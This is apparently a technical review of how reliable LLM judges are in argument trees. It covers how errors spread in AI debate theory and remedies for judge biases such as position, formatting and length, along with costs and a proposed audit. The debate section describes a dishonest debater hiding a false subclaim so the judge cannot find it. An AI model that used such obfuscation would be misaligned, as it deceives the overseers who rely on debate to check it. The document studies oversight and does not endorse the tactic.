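| True situation of the player to move | Chance that the program gets it wrong |
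|---|---|
| Both moves lose | 19% |
| One move wins | 9% |
| Both moves win | 1% |

A lost position looks won if the program misjudges either of the next two positions, so errors nearly double there. Whether errors grow overall depends on the mix of won and lost positions. If positions are independent and about 62% at every level are wins for the player to move, small errors grow by about 24% per level on average.

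Deeper search made chess programs stronger, but in some games it leads to worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises early work on the effect by Beal, Nau and Pearl, who studied artificial games, and a 2010 study by Nau and others that tried to reconcile the explanations for it. The 2010 study found that the effect was worst in games with many possible moves, little similarity between nearby positions, and a scoring function with few distinct values. It was not widespread in real games, though it appeared in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

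Abramson's experiment suggests that it also matters where in the tree a scoring function can recognise wins. He ran a program with two scoring functions, one that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree and one that recognised them at various levels. Searching deeper made the program's decisions worse with the first function but not with the second.

ART doesn't use minimax, so these results are only an analogy, but the analogy partly holds. ART's verdicts have very few distinct values and its accuracy fell with depth, while ArgLLM uses graded scores throughout and its accuracy barely changed. Abramson's result suggests that a tree's accuracy might fall less with depth if some of its arguments ended in something the system could settle with certainty, such as a calculation.

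### Judge error in the theory of debate

Theorists of AI debate have tried to limit how far errors can spread. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debater who breaks a claim into subclaims, then keeps breaking one of those into smaller ones until a human can judge what remains. A dishonest debater can hide one false subclaim among many, so that neither side can find it. For example, the debater might argue that a huge number is prime by claiming that none of a thousand intervals contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing which interval contains a factor.

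Their remedy relies on a property they call *ρ*-stability. A breakdown is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. This must hold however the errors coincide, so the definition covers correlated errors. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem.)

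The value of *ρ* depends on how the conclusion follows from the subclaims:

- If a conclusion needs all of *n* subclaims to be true, one error is enough to overturn it, and *ρ* is *n*.
- If a conclusion needs most studies to support it and two thirds do, errors have to remove a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. *ρ* is then 4.
- If only 50 of 99 studies support the conclusion, any one of the 50 can overturn it, and *ρ* is 50.

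Errors can grow by at most a factor of *ρ* at each level, so by at most *ρ*ᵈ over *d* levels. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the factor is 64. To guarantee that the root is more likely right than wrong, the answers at the bottom would have to be wrong less than 0.8% of the time. Independent errors would do much less damage than this worst case.

In the resulting debate, one side proposes subclaims and the other gives the probability that each is true. The proposer then picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong, and the debate continues from there. The proposer can win with a correct and stable argument but, on average, can't gain from a wrong one. However, some correct arguments lose because they are too sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of their subclaims.

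*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with random checks. The proposer, Alice, states an answer to every subclaim. Her opponent, Bob, can win at once by showing that *ρ* exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and is more likely to choose one that matters more. The debate continues from there until the judge decides the last subclaim.

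If Alice's original answer is wrong, each debate exposes her with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the probability is at least one in 64, so 191 debates would catch her with at least 95% probability. Checking the whole tree would take almost a million judgments if every claim had 99 subclaims. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no method that only asks the judge questions can do fundamentally better on the same tree.

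Neither theory applies directly to an argument tree. Both require that the right answers to the subclaims settle the claim above, but knowing that two opposing facts are true doesn't settle which one matters.

The theories also treat the judge's answers at the bottom of the tree as correct by definition. They limit how errors spread through the tree, but not how many the judge makes. In the example above, suppose the judge errs on 1% of final questions, independently, and Bob wins overall if he wins any of the 191 debates. An honest Alice would then lose 85% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁹¹). Judging Alice by how often she loses would be fairer, but a dishonest Alice may lose only slightly more often than an honest one. If the judge errs 10% of the time, an honest Alice would lose 10% of debates and a dishonest one might lose 11.25%, so telling them apart would take thousands of debates.

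Asking the judge each final question several times would remove random errors much more efficiently, but it would not remove systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) draws the same distinction for human judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors to future work.

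## Which remedies reduce judging errors, and at what cost?

Most remedies reduce only some kinds of error, so a builder needs to know which errors a judge makes before choosing a remedy. Remedies usually require extra calls to the judge for each contest in a tree.

### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik (2026) compared nine judging strategies, including a plain prompt, in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its title with Shi and colleagues' study of position bias. The study tested five judges on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. In the LLMBar comparisons, one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

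The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels. "Both orders" means the judge ran twice, once with the answers in each order, and the program recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. "Reasoning" means the judge analysed the answers step by step before giving its verdict. "Combined" adds a five-criterion rubric to the reasoning prompt and runs it in both orders.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Both orders | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Both orders | Reasoning | Combined |
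|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

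Twenty comparisons against the plain prompt would produce about one "significant" result by chance, so Soumik applied a stricter standard. In the main analysis, three MT-Bench gains met it: the combined strategy for Claude (11.5 points) and Flash (7.5 points), and reasoning for Claude (7.3 points). In a simpler paired test, only the two gains from the combined strategy met it. Gemini Pro and GPT-4o didn't improve significantly under any strategy.

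Some of Flash's gain may come from calling more ties, which would raise its agreement with people without making it better at picking winners. People called a tie on 97 of the 400 pairs, while Flash did so on 17 with the plain prompt and 65 with the combined one. Claude's gain looks more useful for a tree of arguments, because its ties fell from 98 to 50.

Ties are also why judging both orders lowered every score on LLMBar. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so a tie always counts as wrong. When the verdict flips with the order, a single random order would score half a point on average, but a tie scores zero. The drop therefore comes from replacing contradictory verdicts with ties, and doesn't show that a second order makes judges worse.

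### Formatting, length and warnings

Soumik also wrote pairs of texts that a fair judge should call a tie. In fifty of these pairs, the two texts had the same content, but one used headings, lists and bold type and the other was plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.72 for Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Position bias, measured on pairs of identical texts, was at most 0.04.

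This comparison probably understates position bias, because a judge can easily see that two texts are identical. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o called 14 ties with the plain prompt, and judging both orders produced 83, so its verdict must have changed with the order on roughly one pair in six. But the preference for formatting is large. The four judges other than GPT-4o chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two people, one of them Soumik, on 30 of the pairs.

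Reasoning reduced the style bias to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini Pro. In an argument tree, a program can strip the formatting from every argument before the judge sees it, which requires no extra model calls.

Length bias is harder to correct, since no strategy reduced it for every judge. The combined prompt moved GPT-4o's score from −0.04 to 0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to 0.14, both towards favouring longer answers. Limiting the writers' word counts, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, is another remedy that takes no extra calls.

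Adding only the rubric to the prompt changed agreement on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and 2.2 points, and none of these changes was significant. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes two other changes: warning the judge about a particular bias, and having it review its own verdict for bias and then reconsider. For biases other than position, the paper measures how often the judge picks the right answer after the researchers inject the bias. That measure could miss overcorrection, such as when a judge penalizes a long argument for its length even though it is the better one.

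### Cheaper ways to deal with order

Averaging a judge's results over both orders of the answers cancels a constant bias toward one position, but requires a second call. How much this matters depends on the judge. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of answers in 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. If every inconsistency were treated as a tie, Llama would pick a winner on less than a quarter of pairs.

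A builder may not have to swap every pair. Cai and colleagues found that their method for estimating each judge's offset remained stable when only 5% of the pairs had a swapped copy. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) predicts flips from a judge's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. For all four judges, a simple classifier using these numbers predicted flips on new pairs better than one without them. A system could then make the second call only where a flip is likely, but it would need access to the judge's activations.

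### Repeating the question

Running the same judge repeatedly helps only to the extent that its errors vary between runs. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured the correlation between a judge's errors across runs, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax judges.

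Under the paper's statistical model, a judge that is right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.7 between its errors, would reach 70.4% with three votes and 70.6% with five. If its errors were independent, three votes would bring it to 78.4%. The paper's own example is less convincing. Qwen3 1.7B went from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, but a judge that is usually wrong wouldn't gain from voting even if its errors were independent.

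Money for repeated calls is often better spent on a stronger judge. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, gained at most 1.5 points on a large benchmark by taking the majority of 32 runs from judges they had trained. The best judge in Yang, Hou and Yang's study scored 90.0% on LLMBar, 43.7 points more than Qwen3 1.7B.

Anyone who still wants a majority vote of three runs can skip the third run in most cases, because it matters only if the first two disagree.

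### Using the judge's probabilities

Reading the probability a judge gives each answer, instead of only its most probable answer, shows how close the decision was. This takes no extra calls, but not every provider reveals the probabilities.

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared a judge's most probable verdict or score with the probability-weighted average of all its possible answers. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored each RewardBench answer separately from 1 to 9, without explaining their scores, averaging raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

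Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. Llama's most probable score was the same for both answers on 35% of pairs, and the average was higher for the better answer in 69% of those ties. The intrinsic strengths in an argument tree are scores of this kind, so averaging should help there too.

Judges' probabilities were less informative when they wrote explanations. When their scores were averaged, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Explanations usually helped when judges chose directly between two answers, though not for GPT-4o on RewardBench. A builder could therefore try having the judge skip reasoning when it scores arguments and use reasoning when it compares them. Neither setting corrects a judge that is confidently wrong.

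### Ties and abstention

Allowing ties lets a judge express doubt, but it can also discard a slight preference that was right. With explanations and each pair judged in both orders, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 74.2% of RewardBench pairs when it had to pick a winner, and on 73.2% when it could also call a tie. Every RewardBench pair has a winner, so this test doesn't measure how well a judge recognises real ties.

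Abstention uses a judge's uncertainty more systematically. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, average the judge's probabilities over both orders and accept the verdict only if the average is far enough from 50%. They choose the cutoff using examples with known answers. For a target error rate of *α*, the number of errors among *N* accepted examples must satisfy

errors ≤ *α* × *N* − 1

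With a 10% target, 100 accepted examples may therefore contain at most nine errors, which is 10% of 100, minus 1 to allow for the next, unseen case. The method picks the cutoff that accepts the most verdicts within this limit. This guarantees mathematically that the error rate among accepted verdicts will be at most 10% on average. The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the examples closely enough that shuffling them all together wouldn't change the statistics.

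On MT-Bench, excluding pairs that humans judged to be ties, Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on 24.5% of pairs when it had to answer every one. When it could abstain to meet a 10% error target, it answered 54.3% of pairs and was wrong on 9.8% of those. Qwen 2.5 7B answered only 24.6% at the same target. With a 5% target, Llama answered 7.2% of pairs and Qwen answered 1.8%.

At these rates, most trees would be missing verdicts. If a judge had an independent 54.3% chance of answering each contest, it would answer all three contests in a tree of depth two and breadth one only 16% of the time. ART's published algorithm can't handle missing verdicts. A guarantee for each contest also doesn't extend to the root, where errors from several accepted verdicts may combine.

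It might be better to apply the method to whole claims. The builder would run trees on claims with known answers, measure confidence by how far the root's final strength is from 0.5, and choose a cutoff. This is mathematically valid if new claims resemble the calibration claims, though Badshah and colleagues tested only single comparisons. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to more than two candidates by first narrowing the list, then picking a winner only if the judge is confident enough.

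### Training a judge to be consistent

Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama models as judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers, rewarding the models only when they picked the better answer in both orders of presentation. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs the models judged correctly in both orders rose from 32.3% to 42.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 48.6% to 60.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model. An earlier training method reached 56.6% with the larger model and the same data, so most of that model's gain didn't require the new method. The earlier method didn't improve the smaller model.

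Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, also trained a judge to make its single scores agree with its pairwise verdicts. This matters for ART, which blends the two. Training raised agreement with people on one test set from 69.6% to 76.8%, but it raised consistency between scores and verdicts only from 60.6% to 65.5%, so the two still conflicted in about a third of cases.

Training a model to judge doesn't automatically make it ignore the order of the answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order moved the score of one trained judge, RRM-7B, by 46.2 points on one test, while the paper's own judge stayed stable.

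Training a judge takes data and access to the model's weights, but it adds no model calls afterwards. The 8-billion-parameter *FairJudge* model made 1,000 judgments in 79 seconds on one consumer graphics card when it gave only its decisions, and in about 17 minutes when it also wrote its reasoning.

### Panels of different models

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by Rao and Callison-Burch, tested whether a panel can correct a single model's mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash marked texts against rubrics alongside Jev, a decision model. Panels that used the median verdict were never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

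On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of the supposed errors may be cases where the human raters disagreed or followed conventions missing from the rubric. But for a builder who needs to match those raters, requiring a unanimous panel would not have caught most of these errors.

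*SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges. The best of its ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, but cost three times as much. The judges became less accurate when they debated each other.

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to adjust ten judges' ratings towards their consensus. On 100 new prompts, the spread between judges fell by 63%, but the training aimed directly at reducing that spread. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, which is better evidence that the method helps. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

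Rao and Callison-Burch found a more practical use for several models, which is to save money. A cheap judge answers first and passes only its uncertain cases to an expensive one. Even with the cutoffs for uncertainty chosen in hindsight, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, but it often matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

Disagreement between models can also be a warning sign. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends running at least two models on the same output, repeating the runs, and measuring the models' agreement with people after correcting for chance. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because judges can miss the same false claims. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for situations where this tends to happen and sends risky approvals to be checked against sources.

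### The cost of a whole tree

In a complete tree of breadth *b*, each statement above the bottom level needs *b*² contests. There is one such statement at the root, 2*b* on the next level, (2*b*)² on the one after, and so on. With depth *d*, the total is

contests = *b*² × ((2*b*)ᵈ − 1) ÷ (2*b* − 1)

| Breadth | Depth | Contests | Calls with both orders | Calls with both orders, three runs each |
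|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| 2 | 3 | 84 | 168 | 504 |
| 3 | 2 | 63 | 126 | 378 |

A panel of three models would triple the call counts in the last column again, to 360 calls for the tree of depth two and breadth two. Scoring that tree's 20 arguments one by one takes another 20 calls per judge.

Soumik's combined strategy, which uses both orders, cost about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini Flash and $0.015 with Claude. Twenty contests per claim would therefore cost about 2 cents with Gemini Flash or 30 cents with Claude, and running each contest three times would raise that to 6 or 90 cents. These costs are affordable for one important claim but add up over thousands.

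### Where extra calls do most good

Checking the contests nearest the root first is a reasonable rule of thumb, but when the intrinsic strengths are equal, the three verdicts in ART's tree of depth two and breadth one count equally. In the Great Wall example, rechecking only the direct contest would have confirmed the one verdict that was already helping.

It is better to calculate which verdicts matter. A program can reverse each saved verdict in turn and recompute the conclusion at the root without calling the judge. If the conclusion changes, that verdict is worth checking. The program has to repeat the calculation after any correction, because different verdicts may now be decisive.

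In the three-contest tree, no single verdict is decisive if all three favour the same side. If each verdict is independently right about the root 70% of the time, 37% of trees are unanimous. In the other 63%, the two verdicts on the winning side are decisive. In these trees, checking those two, and the third if one of them changes, gives the same answer as checking all three. Unanimous trees would go unchecked, so the builder would check fewer than two contests per tree on average. With independent errors, about 7% of the unanimous trees would be wrong, and shared errors would raise that figure.

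The check should use a different method from the original judgment, or it may repeat the same mistake. In the Great Wall example, calculating the angle the wall covers when seen from the Moon would settle the direct contest better than any number of further verdicts.

### A proposed audit of the whole tree

The following audit is a proposal based on the evidence, and none of the studies cited here has tested it. It measures how often irrelevant changes alter the root conclusion, which matters more to a user than how often they alter a single verdict.

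The builder first generates the trees for a sample of claims, strips the formatting and keeps the arguments fixed. Otherwise, new arguments could change the conclusion and hide what the judge is doing. The program then runs each tree once as usual and once after each of these changes:

| Change | What should happen to the root conclusion | What an unexpected result suggests | Comparisons at breadth and depth two |
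|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything again unchanged | Stay the same | Random variation | 20 |
| Swap the order in every contest | Stay the same | Position bias | 20 |
| Exchange the names of the two sides | Stay the same | Preference for a label | 20 |
| Reverse the root claim | Reverse | Preference for supporters, or sensitivity to the claim's wording | 4 |
| Replace the judge with one from another family | Stay the same | At least one judge is wrong | 20 |

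With the original run, this makes 104 comparisons per claim. At Soumik's prices, auditing 100 claims would cost about $5 with Gemini Flash or $78 with Claude. The main result for each change is

root change rate = claims with an unexpected root conclusion ÷ all claims tested

The names should be neutral, such as M and N. Exchanging "supporting" and "attacking" would simply give the judge false information.

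Reversing a claim, for example from "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" to "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon", swaps its supporters and attackers. Each argument should keep its intrinsic strength and stay in its original slot, so that position doesn't affect the result. The lower contests concern the arguments themselves, so their verdicts can stay the same. If the root starts at 0.5, ART's formulas treat the two sides symmetrically, so any failure of the verdict to reverse comes from the judge, unless the root ends at exactly 0.5. ART labels such a root "false" either way, so the audit should count those cases separately.

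The unchanged rerun is the baseline for the other rows. If 5 of 100 conclusions change on a rerun and 20 change after swapping the order of the arguments, order probably affects the result. With only 100 claims, the 95% confidence interval for that 20% rate is still wide, at about 13% to 29%.

The program should also save the judge's raw answers and count those it can't read. In a debate experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang, the program recorded a first-round verdict as A whenever it couldn't read it. It kept no record of how often this happened, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of an apparent gain of up to 31.7 points came from the debate.

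A judge that always picked the longer argument would pass every test except perhaps the one that replaces the judge. The sample should therefore include claims with known answers, and the builder should report accuracy on them alongside the change rates.
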